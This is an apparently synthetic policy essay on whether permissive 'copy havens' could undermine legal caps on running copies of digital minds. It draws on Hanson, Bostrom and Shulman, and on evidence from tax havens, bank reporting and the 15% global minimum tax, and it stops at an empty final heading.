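# Copy Havens: How Permissive Jurisdictions Could Undermine Caps on Digital Minds

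## Caps on digital copies and the argument that havens would defeat them

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers, such as an emulation of a particular human brain or an AI system with interests of its own. A cap is a legal limit on how many copies of such minds may run. It could apply to one mind, one owner or a whole jurisdiction. No state has such a cap today, and philosophers and AI developers disagree about whether any current AI system is a mind. There are still serious arguments for limiting copies, but an old objection is that a country with looser rules, called a copy haven, could let outsiders run the copies that their own states forbid.

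### What a cap would count

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) gave an early account of how emulation might work. Researchers would first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes. They would then take a real brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the assembled model on a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the whole model should respond as the original person would, even though nobody understands how the brain works at any higher level. Hanson calls the result an upload. Someone could copy an upload by reading out its state and writing it into a second computer while the first keeps running. The two minds would be identical at first and drift apart as their experiences differed.

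An AI system is software from the start, so copying one requires no brain scan, and many specialists expect this kind of digital mind to arrive first. In Caviola and Saad's (2025) survey of 67 people with relevant expertise, *Futures with Digital Minds*, the median estimates were a 50% chance that the first digital mind will be a machine-learning system and a 15% chance that it will be a brain simulation.

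A stored file does no work and has no experiences until someone runs it, so a cap would apply to copies that are currently running. These are hard to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives the example of one model on one cluster of chips that holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. An inspector could count one mind there or a hundred. Speed causes a second difficulty. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a mind running at double speed lives through two days in one. An owner limited to ten copies could get around the cap by running each one faster. A law that counted computing power instead of copies would close this loophole, but it would measure something other than minds.

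People disagree about whether such a law would apply to anything that exists today. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, states that AIs are not conscious, and attacks the AI company Anthropic for publishing a constitution that tells its model Claude that its moral status is uncertain. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that nobody can still dismiss the possibility that frontier systems are conscious. Most specialists have doubted that conscious AI systems exist yet but expect them later. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that they will exist by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median of 65% for 2100, though the sample probably leans towards people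 who already take digital minds seriously.

If digital minds do come, there could be a great many. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. This estimate counts systems with outward traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious.

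Governments have done little to prepare. Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international body with a plan for the emergence of digital minds, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that almost nobody has tried to work out how the law should protect them. Legislators who have acted have mostly addressed AI's legal status rather than how many copies may run. For example, James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports on a bill that would confirm that an AI cannot be a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability.

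### Reasons for limiting copies

Bostrom and Shulman give three reasons for regulating the reproduction of digital minds, all based on how quickly such minds can be copied. A human child takes most of two decades to become a voter or a worker, while a copy of an adult mind needs only hardware to run on.

Elections are the clearest case. If a party can manufacture minds that reliably support its cause, a one-person, one-vote rule gives power to whoever can pay for the most copies. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that such a society must either change its voting rule or regulate the creation of these minds. Changing the rule would solve the problem without a cap. In the earlier *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates.

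The second worry is that copying could undermine a universal safety net. Suppose a state pays every resident mind an equal basic income out of a fund of fixed size. Each doubling of the population halves the payment. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a digital mind could live on much less than a human, so the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive while still covering the cost of another copy, and the number of claimants would keep rising. Distributing the fund according to benefit would be worse for humans. In their illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life, so a fund that tried to buy as much life as possible would spend almost nothing on humans. These figures are hypothetical, but the argument requires only a large difference in the cost of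 living and copying that outpaces the growth of the tax base.

Their remaining reason is the welfare of the copies themselves. Human parents usually care what happens to their children, but a firm or state that makes digital minds for profit may not. Bostrom and Shulman want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives, whether because of how they are treated or how they are built. This supports a limit on numbers less directly than the safety net does. A cap would reduce the number of minds that live badly, but it would not help those within the limit, and a licence with conditions on treatment might do more.

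"Regulation" here covers several rules, and a cap is only one of them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. They argue that societies would surely restrict the practice, since even a few enthusiasts could bankrupt any welfare system. The law might require parents to post a bond that covers each child's needs, or it might issue reproductive permits by quota, which comes closest to a cap. Any of these rules would need enforcement inside computers, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that society would have to monitor privately owned hardware capable of housing minds. They suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind that has full access, reports whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of the visit.

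Neither paper firmly advocates caps. Bostrom and Shulman called their propositions tentative and said that a call for government regulation would be premature. Shulman and Bostrom also acknowledge that comparable restrictions on humans would infringe reproductive liberty, and that anyone who values creating good new lives must count each happy mind that a cap prevents as a loss.

### Hanson's case for allowing copies

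Hanson predicted the same explosion in numbers and the same fall in wages, but wanted states to permit it anyway. His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether copies of herself exist. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living, even though it might start out in debt for its own hardware. She keeps agreeing until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept. Even if most uploads refused such offers, a few who accepted could supply the whole market for contract lawyers, and pay would settle near the lowest wage any of them would take.

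Hanson thought total wealth would still grow because so much more work would get done. People who owned land, or shares in the firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and get richer. If voters demanded action, politicians would do better to tax uploads and copies and compensate the losers than to forbid copying. Hanson also thought delay would increase inequality, because computers would keep getting cheaper during a ban. Once uploading began, copies of the first few dozen uploads could then fill almost every job before latecomers had a chance.

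The scheme's weak point is distribution. People whose only asset is their ability to work lose unless they actually receive the compensation, and Hanson concedes that political systems have often failed to find such bargains. He also notes that if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take from the poor and pay the relatively rich.

Hanson has a deeper disagreement with Bostrom and Shulman about consent. Hanson thinks uploads who choose many poor copies over one rich one have shown what they prefer. Bostrom and Shulman don't think consent is a reliable safeguard, because an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, and a manufacturer could engineer that compliance. A reader who agrees with Hanson will think a cap protects much less.

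### The haven argument

Hanson did not expect a prohibition to hold. He argued that without world government or strong multilateral agreements, some country would eventually develop uploads, so a ban elsewhere would only delay the transition. Even under a world government, people might use cryptography to hide continued copying. This is an early statement of the haven argument, but it is only two sentences long, offers no evidence, and addresses a slightly different question. Hanson was asking whether uploads would come to exist anywhere, which requires only one country to develop them. A cap limits how many copies run, so it might remain largely intact even if one country hosted a few thousand.

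Some respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey had the same thought. Some expected production to move to places with cheaper energy or infrastructure, or to the oceans or space, where fewer restrictions might apply. Asked about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, some warned that countries outside it would continue and would pressure the others to defect. Only 8 of 65 respondents called the moratorium bad, but they had been told to set aside feasibility and enforcement, which are the problems havens raise.

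Lawyers and economists use the term regulatory arbitrage for the general practice of placing an activity under the law of a looser jurisdiction while still serving customers or owners elsewhere. The argument below applies this idea to capping states, meaning those that have adopted a cap and try to enforce it.

1. Demand for the forbidden copies persists.
2. Some state will permit them.
3. That state can host them in large numbers.
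4. The capping states cannot reach them there.
5. What escapes is enough to defeat the purpose of the cap.

The conclusion holds only if all five claims are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the probability that all five were true would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. But they are not independent. High profits from forbidden copies would sustain demand, tempt a host government and pay for the hardware, so the probability could be well above 33%. Still, the argument could fail in several separate places, even though it sounds like common sense.

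Demand persists only if people want more copies than the cap allows and would still want them at a haven's price and with the added legal risk. As in Hanson's example of a lawyer, a copy that works is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs. A cap that keeps such workers scarce also keeps their pay up, which makes a forbidden copy more profitable. Demand for companions is more limited, because one person has time for only so many. Shiller expects virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters to make up most digital minds in the median case, whereas the median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey thought that only 10% would have a social function. The two use different definitions of a digital mind, which may explain part of the gap. If Shiller is closer to the truth, a generous cap might leave a haven with few customers.

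Permission requires a government that lets outsiders run the copies and keeps letting them after the capping states complain. That government must expect to gain more from taxes, fees or growth than it loses in the dispute. Premise 2 looks easy to satisfy because one such government is enough if it can host copies at scale. The haven could even be a great power, if the United States or China stayed outside a cap. The median forecasts in Caviola and Saad put 40% of digital mind production in the United States and 30% in China ten years after the first digital mind.

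Hosting takes a file, chips, electricity and network links, and only the file is easy to move. In one calculation, Caviola and Saad assume that a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations per second. A million copies would then need 10^21, and a trillion would need 10^27. Shiller doubts that computing power will be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, but that judgement concerns the world's whole supply. For Premise 3 to hold, a large enough share of that supply must be in the haven or available for it to buy.

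Capping states could extend their reach into a haven by pressuring its government, punishing their own residents who own or hire copies there, or targeting the banks, insurers, chip suppliers and network operators on which the haven's customers depend. Premise 4 is true only if each of these routes fails or is too burdensome for the capping states to pursue. The inspectors that Bostrom and Shulman imagine could not enter a foreign data centre without the host's consent, but the haven's customers and their money may remain in the capping states.

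Premise 5 depends on leakage, the share of the copies prevented in capping states that run elsewhere because of the cap. If a cap stops 1,000 copies at home and 300 of them run in a haven instead, leakage is 30%, and the world has 700 fewer copies than it would have without the cap. Whether this leakage defeats the cap depends on the cap's purpose. Copies abroad cannot vote or draw benefits in a capping state unless it admits them. They could still sell their work across the border and lower wages there, and on Hanson's reasoning a handful of willing originals would be enough to cause this if the haven could run enough copies of them. If the purpose was to prevent miserable lives, each of the 300 is a harm wherever it runs, but the cap has still prevented the other 700.

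## What makes a country a copy haven

A jurisdiction is a copy haven, relative to a given cap, if its law lets people or firms subject to that cap run more copies than it allows. A country where they run the extra copies illegally does not qualify, nor does one that lets only its own residents run them. Even a country with very permissive rules is a copy haven only if some other state forbids what it allows.

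### Five ties to a country

A single running copy can have ties to five countries. Suppose a Canadian architect becomes an upload, and Canada enters her in a register of original minds. A German investor owns a copy of her. A Delaware company operates the copy on servers in Iceland and sells its drawings to builders in Japan. Each government could try to limit the copy in a different way, depending on its tie to it.

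| Tie | What a cap could count | What a haven would offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Copies running on machines in the territory | Servers open to foreign customers (a hosting haven) |
| Operator | Copies run by companies formed under the state's law | A company form that no cap covers (a company haven) |
| Owner | Copies that residents own | Residence, or a legal owner who stands in for the real one (an ownership haven) |
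| Original mind | All copies of a mind on the state's register | A register that enters a copy as a new original (a registry haven) |
| Buyer | Copies whose work customers in the territory buy | Customers who may buy freely (a market haven) |

To be a haven, a country only has to offer the connection that the cap uses to decide which copies count. If Germany counts copies on German servers, an investor living there only needs a foreign data centre. If Germany counts every copy that a resident owns, using servers in Iceland does not help, and she must emigrate or put the copies in someone else's name. Shipowners already separate such connections by living in one country and registering their ships in another.

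The register of originals is the strangest of the five because humans have no equivalent. A cap set per mind would need one so that officials could tell which copies belong to which original. A dishonest foreign registrar could enter a copy as a new person on its first day, and an honest one might do so after ten years if the copy had changed enough from the original.

### Places that resemble havens

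The word "haven" fits best where outsiders face no effective limit on copies. Suppose one state allows ten copies per owner, while its neighbour allows a hundred and enforces that limit against everyone. The neighbour is then a haven for only ninety extra copies per owner. This is an ordinary disagreement between regulators, and the stricter state can calculate the worst that could result.

A state with no law on copying digital minds is a haven by default, at least where people may do whatever no law forbids. But it could pass a law restricting copying as soon as next year. An owner with expensive hardware in the country would therefore prefer a statute that explicitly permits copying, and a government that wants the business has a reason to pass one.

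Other states might forbid the copies but lack the inspectors to stop them. The result may look the same as in a true haven, but an owner there risks seizure and has no court to turn to. The capping states can also offer training, money or inspectors to a government that shares their aim, whereas a true haven would refuse that help.

Secret hosting inside a capping state does not involve a haven. The state already has authority over the machine and its owner, and only has to find them. Closing every haven would not stop it, so blaming havens for a failed cap requires evidence that the missing copies went abroad.

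### Hard cases

The definition assumes that a copy runs in a particular place, but it may not. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, opens with a story in which agents built on several companies' models take part in the same events, and asks how many AI actors there are. It notes that even today, a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances based on multiple models.

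A copy's computation might run in equal parts in three countries, two with caps and one without. If each cap covers only copies that run wholly within the country's territory, any owner can avoid it by running a small part of the computation abroad, and the third country becomes a haven by hosting that part. If each cap covers any copy that runs partly within the territory, the owner has to move the whole computation out of the capped countries to avoid both caps. The broader rule closes the gap, but it counts the same copy twice, using up a place under each cap.

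A country that stores a million copies of digital minds but runs none of them is not a haven from a cap on running copies. It could quickly become one if it also had the hardware and changed its law. A state worried about this could limit storage too, but that would restrict backups, which may be an upload's only protection against death.

A copy that runs at a thousandth of normal speed experiences about a day and a half in four years, and a thousand such copies do as much work as one ordinary copy. If the cap counts running copies, a country that hosts more of them than the cap allows is a haven. If it counts computing power, the thousand together use only one copy's allowance. The better measure depends on the purpose of the cap. Slow copies barely affect wages and have little time to suffer, but a thousand of them would still add a thousand voters if they were put on the electoral roll.

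Owners can use shell companies to evade a per-owner cap. Someone with a limit of ten copies could form twenty companies and run two hundred. If the companies are formed under the capping state's own law, this is domestic evasion. If they are foreign and their home country hides who controls them, that country is an ownership haven, even if every copy runs on a server near the owner. The remedy in either case is to trace each copy to a human being. *How to Count AIs* calls this "thin" identification and proposes a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, which AIs would run and humans would own. This would give every copy an owner on paper, but one person could still own twenty such corporations, so officials would have to add up each person's holdings.

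Finally, a great power might decline to join the cap. If it lets foreign firms run copies, it is a haven, just as a small island would be, because the definition does not depend on size or motive. If it reserves its data centres for its own residents, it is not a haven, even if billions of copies run there. Those copies are also not leakage if they would have run even without the cap. In that case the cap has too little coverage, meaning that too much of the relevant activity lies outside it, and pressure on havens cannot fix that.

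### How one firm might respond

A haven's appeal depends on what owners expect the capping state to do next. *AI regulation* (2025), by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes this kind of problem as a game between governments and AI companies. First a government decides whether to regulate. The company then complies or evades, for instance by exploiting differences between jurisdictions. If it evades, the government either tolerates this or steps up enforcement, which may mean extending its law to conduct abroad. The company can still respond by leaving the market.

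Marlow, an invented translation firm, runs 1,000 copies of a skilled translator, each of which earns it $20,000 a year. Customers at home use the work of 600 copies, and customers abroad use the other 400. Marlow's home state now sets a cap of 100 copies per owner. A haven will host any number, but each copy would earn only $15,000 a year there, and Marlow would pay an extra $3 million a year in overheads. For simplicity, Marlow must keep all its copies in one place.

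| Outcome | Copies still running | Marlow's yearly profit | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow complies | 100 at home | $2 million | 0% |
| Marlow moves and the state tolerates it | 1,000 in the haven | $12 million | 100% |
| Marlow moves, the state bars its sales, and it gives up the home market | 400 in the haven | $3 million | 40% |

Marlow moves whether it expects its sales at home to be tolerated or banned. Lancieri and colleagues think tolerance is common where a government lacks the technical capacity or political will to close loopholes, especially if enforcement needs cooperation across borders. Even with a ban, Marlow would make $3 million by moving, compared with $2 million by complying. The ban protects human translators at home from Marlow's competition and cuts the number of copies from 1,000 to 400, but not to 100. Marlow would comply with the cap of 100 only if its foreign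 customers needed fewer than about 333 copies, because leaving the home market would then pay less than complying.

Enforcement also doesn't have to be certain to make withdrawal more profitable than evasion. Suppose Marlow could keep selling at home illegally and would pay a $20 million fine if caught. With a yearly chance *p* of being caught, evasion is worth 12 − 20*p* million dollars on average. This falls below the $3 million from withdrawal once *p* is above 45%. These figures are made up, but they show why the size of the market outside the cap can matter as much as the size of the fine.

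The article also considers many states and firms together, but one outcome it describes, the "Brussels effect", applies poorly to caps. Under this effect, a company follows the strictest rule everywhere because making separate versions of a product costs too much. For example, Apple moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the European Union required them. Marlow would save nothing by obeying a cap in countries without one, since the copies it runs there need no redesign. A cap would therefore be unlikely to spread this way unless the capping states counted a firm's copies worldwide.

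Lancieri and colleagues predict that states will guard their independence over matters such as computing infrastructure and cooperate selectively, perhaps in clubs of countries with similar interests. They expect neither a Brussels effect nor global harmonisation in the near future. They base these predictions on a stylised model and on past cases from competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. This evidence can't establish how many firms would move. The model also leaves out uploads' own choices, which could matter a great deal, since an upload might have its own views about where to live and might emigrate even if its operator would rather comply.

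### What writers on digital minds expect

The essay *Three kinds of digital minds governance* also warns, in less detail, that local prevention may merely drive developers to create digital minds in other jurisdictions. In the essay, prevention can include lowering the expected number of digital minds as well as stopping them from existing at all, so a cap would be a partial form of it. The essay adds that rules protecting existing digital minds could have the same effect, so a state that replaced its cap with strict welfare standards might still lose developers to a haven.

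The same essay treats concealment as a separate danger. If the law penalises systems that show signs of being digital minds, developers may remove the signs without changing whatever makes the systems matter morally. For a firm that can do this cheaply, hiding its systems at home may be easier than moving them abroad.

A companion essay, *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, still favours prevention for now, and lists international agreements on the treatment of digital minds among the conditions that might justify ending it. But if the haven argument is right, prevention would need something like those agreements from the start.

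United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published in March 2026, extends the worry to AI rules in general. It compares developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast, and proposes that countries recognise one another's safety certificates. Mutual recognition would suit a licence better than a cap. Two states can accept the same safety test without knowing what the other has approved, but they would have to pool their counts to enforce a shared limit of ten copies per owner. None of these three pieces gives an example of a developer that has moved to escape such a rule.

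### Laws that already diverge

American states have begun to disagree about the legal status of AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022 that deny AI systems legal personhood, consciousness or both, and lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as having enacted bans on personhood. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) says that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person" for interpreting statutes, which would leave three bans. Utah's ban stops any governmental entity from granting or recognising an AI's personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found no expiry date in any of the laws and bills it examined, and reported a pending court challenge to Utah's law.

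Delaware may go the other way. A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a type of company managed by an AI agent, called an artificial intelligence company (AIC). In references to the manager, the word "person" would include an AI agent. Each AIC would have a single owner, either a human or one of several ordinary kinds of Delaware company, and the list does not include another AIC. A state committee would admit applicants to a 30-month trial programme. Nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). The chairman of the US House Oversight Committee requested documents about it in October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

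Backers of Delaware's plan use the haven argument as a reason to permit AI-run commerce. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that without a careful American home, this commerce will go offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They give no example of this, and both have a stake in the plan. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees bring in about a third of the state's revenue.

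The existing bans might not conflict with Delaware's plan because, as AI Frontiers observes, they do not address whether non-persons may run a corporation. Ohio's pending bill, by contrast, would prohibit AI systems from holding a leadership position in a business entity or owning property, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). The bill is still in a House committee, according to its page on the legislature's site, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (Ohio Senate). If both bills passed, an Ohio resident could form a Delaware company that owns an AIC, and so get a kind of manager that Ohio would forbid its own firms to have.

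That would make Delaware a company haven from Ohio's rule, but still not a copy haven. If a state later capped copies per owner, the AIC's records would identify the company or person behind it. The draft keeps those records from the public. It would allow, but not require, Delaware officials to share them with a foreign regulator that has authority over the firm.

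## Tax havens and why states sell permissive law

Delaware earns income from company fees, and other governments have taken this kind of trade much further. A tax haven offers foreigners low taxes, financial secrecy or both, and in return earns fees, jobs and some tax from people who would otherwise have no reason to deal with it. Economists have studied this trade for decades, so it is the best evidence on whether some state will always permit what others forbid, and on what happened when larger states tried to make that permission worthless.

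### Why small states gain most

When a government cuts its tax rate, it collects less on the profits it already taxes but gains revenue from any profits the cut attracts. Suppose a small state's firms earn $1 billion a year and pay 25%, or $250 million. Cutting the rate to 5% reduces that to $50 million, a loss of $200 million. The state recovers the loss once foreign companies report $4 billion of profit there, which one large multinational could supply. A country whose firms earn $1 trillion would need to attract $4 trillion to break even on the same cut. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, estimated that multinationals shifted about a quarter of that to all havens in 2022, Agence Europe reported.

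The same reasoning applies to copies of digital minds. A haven that charged $500 a year for each of a million copies would earn $500 million a year. That is over $1,600 per resident in a country of 300,000, but about $6 in a country of 80 million. The larger country also has more workers whose wages the copies might undercut. If the copies sold all their work abroad, hosting them would have almost no effect on wages in the smaller country.

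Roughly 15% of countries are tax havens, according to *Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009). They tend to be small, rich and well governed. For a typical country with under a million people, the estimated chance of being a haven rises from 26% to 61% as its governance improves from about Brazil's level to Portugal's. An earlier version of the paper (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006) gave 24% and 63%. The estimates control for other differences between countries, but being a haven could also improve governance, since haven income can pay for good courts.

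Tax havens tend to be well governed, likely because a company that puts its profits in a country must trust the government not to seize them or triple the tax rate the next year. A badly run state can't offer that assurance. The owner of a copy needs it even more, because expensive machines are harder to move out of a country than money. A copy haven would therefore probably be an orderly, prosperous state rather than a lawless one. Larger states can threaten such a state's banks, treaties and reputation.

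This evidence supports the premise that some state will permit the copies, but less strongly than "always" implies. Most countries are not tax havens, and on these estimates even a small, well-governed country has only about a 60% chance of being one. Hosting forbidden minds might also trouble a haven's voters more than low taxes do. Still, one willing state could be enough to undermine a cap.

### How much goes to havens

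Companies shift profits by changing where those profits are recorded. A drug company might sell a patent to its subsidiary in a haven, which then charges the rest of the group for using it. Much of the profit is then recorded in the haven, though the laboratories and factories stay where they were. Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, estimate that the share of foreign profits shifted to havens rose from 4% in 1975 to 34% in 2023.

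Nobody can observe profit shifting directly, so Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, infer it by comparing how much profit foreign-owned and local firms in a country report per dollar of wages. In several low-tax countries, they found that foreign-owned firms were about ten times as profitable by this measure. Suppose local firms in a haven report 40 cents of profit per dollar of wages, while foreign-owned firms report $4. If the foreign-owned firms pay $1 billion in wages, they report $4 billion in profit, and the method treats the $3.6 billion above the local norm as shifted. Some of that gap may be real, because a foreign chip factory could be far more profitable than local bakeries without any accounting tricks.

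Estimates of the lost tax differ widely. The EU Tax Observatory put it at almost 10% of the corporate tax that governments collect worldwide, which would be more than €300 billion at 2024 revenue levels. An undated article, the World Economic Forum's *Countries lose an estimated $125 billion in tax revenue each year*, gives less than half as much. Its method is to check whether countries with more investment from havens report unusually low profits. Other research uses the reports that multinationals file for each country, which have contained errors. The Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) explains that before 2020 many companies counted dividends from their own subsidiaries as profit, so the same money could be counted several times. This made havens look more profitable than they were and their tax rates look lower.

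Individuals use havens too. Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025), in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023*, estimate that households held about $13 trillion in foreign financial centres in 2023, or roughly 10% of world GDP. They estimate the securities held offshore from the gap between the world's recorded liabilities and its recorded assets. If a French resident holds American shares through a Swiss bank, American statisticians record a liability to a foreigner. French statisticians usually can't see the matching asset, and the Swiss rightly leave it out because the owner isn't Swiss.

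China and the Gulf oil exporters do not report everything that their central banks and state funds own, so Faye and colleagues estimate those assets and remove them from the gap. They also assume that bank deposits make up a constant 18% of the total. For centres outside Switzerland, they assume that securities are distributed in the same pattern as bank deposits, so the world total is more reliable than the figure for any one haven.

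With that caution, the changes since 2001 are evidence on whether closing one haven helps. Switzerland managed almost half of all offshore wealth before the 2008 financial crisis and now manages 22%. Over the whole period, Hong Kong's share rose from 4% to 20%, the United Kingdom's from 8% to 20% and the United States' from 2% to 10%. Total offshore wealth stayed near 10% of world GDP throughout. Asia's growth explains part of the shift, but some of the money probably moved because Swiss secrecy had become less reliable. Faye and colleagues cite research showing that depositors moved money to the United States from havens that had agreed to share bank data.

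### How bank reporting reduced evasion

Tax evasion can change even when the total held abroad stays steady. Holding money abroad is legal as long as the owner reports it, and for decades most owners didn't. The early remedies did little. In 2005, Swiss banks began to withhold tax on interest paid to residents of the European Union. Deposits in Europeans' names promptly fell, and deposits in the names of owners from other financial centres rose by a similar amount, apparently because Europeans had put their accounts in the names of shell companies. Havens later agreed to answer officials' requests for information, but this helped only when the officials already had a particular suspect.

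The United States then took a stronger measure, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010. It requires foreign banks to identify and report accounts that belong to Americans. A bank that refuses loses 30% of many of the payments it receives from the United States. Few international banks could accept that loss, so they had reason to press their own governments, and governments had a strong reason to change any secrecy laws that prohibited the reports.

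More than 100 jurisdictions have since adopted a similar system among themselves, the Common Reporting Standard. Suppose a French dentist has €2 million in a Singapore bank. The bank must find out where she is resident for tax purposes. Each year it reports her balance and income to the Singapore authorities, who send the figures to France, where officials can compare them with her tax return. If she holds the money through a personal holding company, the bank is supposed to look past the company and report her. Bomare and Collin (2025) explain in *When Bankers Become Informants* that tax authorities already rely at home on information from someone other than the taxpayer, and that the standard extends this method to foreign accounts.

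Evasion seems to have fallen a lot. Faye and colleagues cite estimates that owners failed to report 90–95% of offshore wealth in 2007–08, while Danish data from the new system suggest that only 17% of Danes' foreign financial wealth is still hidden. The first figure is not specific to Denmark, where tax enforcement may be unusually good, so comparing the two could overstate the worldwide improvement. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* says offshore evasion fell by a factor of three.

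The most detailed evidence comes from Norway, where *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) matched records of bank transfers to tax returns. Before 2013, when the G20 countries committed to automatic exchange, households that moved a large sum to a haven paid about 7% less tax afterwards. After 2013 the drop was under 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who became rich were also much less likely to send money to havens. The paper compares two periods in one country, so other changes may have contributed. It also checked whether the money had begun to travel through holding companies instead, but those transfers had become less common too.

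The remaining gaps vary by region. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, estimate that 48% of the offshore wealth of the Middle East and North Africa, and 37% of sub-Saharan Africa's, falls outside any automatic exchange, often because governments lack the staff or systems to take part. The United States never joined the common standard. It receives data under FATCA but sends much less back, and its banks do not have to identify the people behind company accounts. Latin Americans keep about 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. If that money stays effectively secret, the share of offshore wealth that the region's governments might learn about falls from 76% to 44%.

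States with caps could adapt the reporting system used for bank accounts. Data centres abroad would identify the owner of each copy and report the number to the owner's home government, which would compare it with the cap. But two conditions that helped with bank accounts might be missing. First, most countries already taxed their residents' worldwide income, so governments only needed the reports to work out what people owed. If a cap applied only to copies at home, foreign copies would be legal and reporting them would change nothing. Second, banks know how much money each account holds, whereas a data centre may not know whether a customer's program is a mind, or how many minds it contains.

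### The 15% minimum tax

Bank reporting does little to stop profit shifting, because multinationals mostly report their haven profits openly. In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15%, known as Pillar Two, for corporate groups with annual revenue above €750 million. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the negotiations.

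Suppose Aster, an invented German group above the threshold, earns €100 million in a haven and pays €5 million (5%) in tax there. The minimum would be €15 million, so Aster owes a top-up of €10 million. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* explains the order in which governments may collect the top-up, and how that order changed for American groups in 2026.

| Order | Who may collect Aster's €10 million | If Aster were American |
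|---|---|---|
| First | The haven, through a domestic top-up tax | The haven still may |
| Second | Germany, as the parent's home, through the income inclusion rule | No country may use this rule |
| Third | Other countries where Aster operates, through the undertaxed profits rule | No country may use this rule |

Aster pays €15 million in total whichever government collects the top-up. A haven that keeps its 5% rate therefore no longer saves Aster anything, and it lets Germany collect €10 million that the haven could collect itself. Many havens have introduced their own top-up taxes. By May 2026, RegFollower counted 50 jurisdictions, including the Bahamas, whose domestic top-up taxes had completed the OECD's qualification process.

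Some havens now earn more than before. Ireland expects €5 billion from the higher rate next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) collects reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. Guernsey's treasury lead said fewer than 10% of its multinationals were leaving because of the increase. Some of those that stayed probably valued its courts, its bankers or not having to move, as Dharmapala and Hines's findings suggest.

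*MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, published by the OECD in July 2026, is the first study of how companies responded to the tax. It compares multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it, before and after the tax began in 2024. The firms above the threshold paid higher effective rates, with no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment (OECD 2026). Thomas, writing for Reuters, puts the estimated first-year revenue at €79–109 billion, or 2.4–3.4% of corporate tax receipts worldwide. The OECD had predicted more, but for a later stage of the reform.

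One year is too short to show whether firms will relocate, and a company just above the threshold may not behave like one a hundred times its size. The OECD was also assessing its own policy. In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, Michel (2026) argues that the tax raises only modest revenue for strikingly large costs. Koch, Rehrl and Spengel make a similar complaint about the European Union's wider rules against tax avoidance in *More Is Not Always Better*. They think the rules closed particular channels but added limited revenue for the complexity they created.

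The minimum tax is an awkward model for a cap because it applies only to "excess" profits, after an allowance for payroll and physical assets such as buildings and machines. If Aster had enough staff and equipment in the haven to exempt €20 million, its top-up would fall from €10 million to €8 million. The 2026 changes made more room for tax incentives tied to real activity. The negotiators wanted to stop companies from shifting profits without moving the business that earned them, so they went easier on companies that had actually moved. A data centre running forbidden copies is the kind of real activity that these rules favour.

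### How the United States exempted its companies

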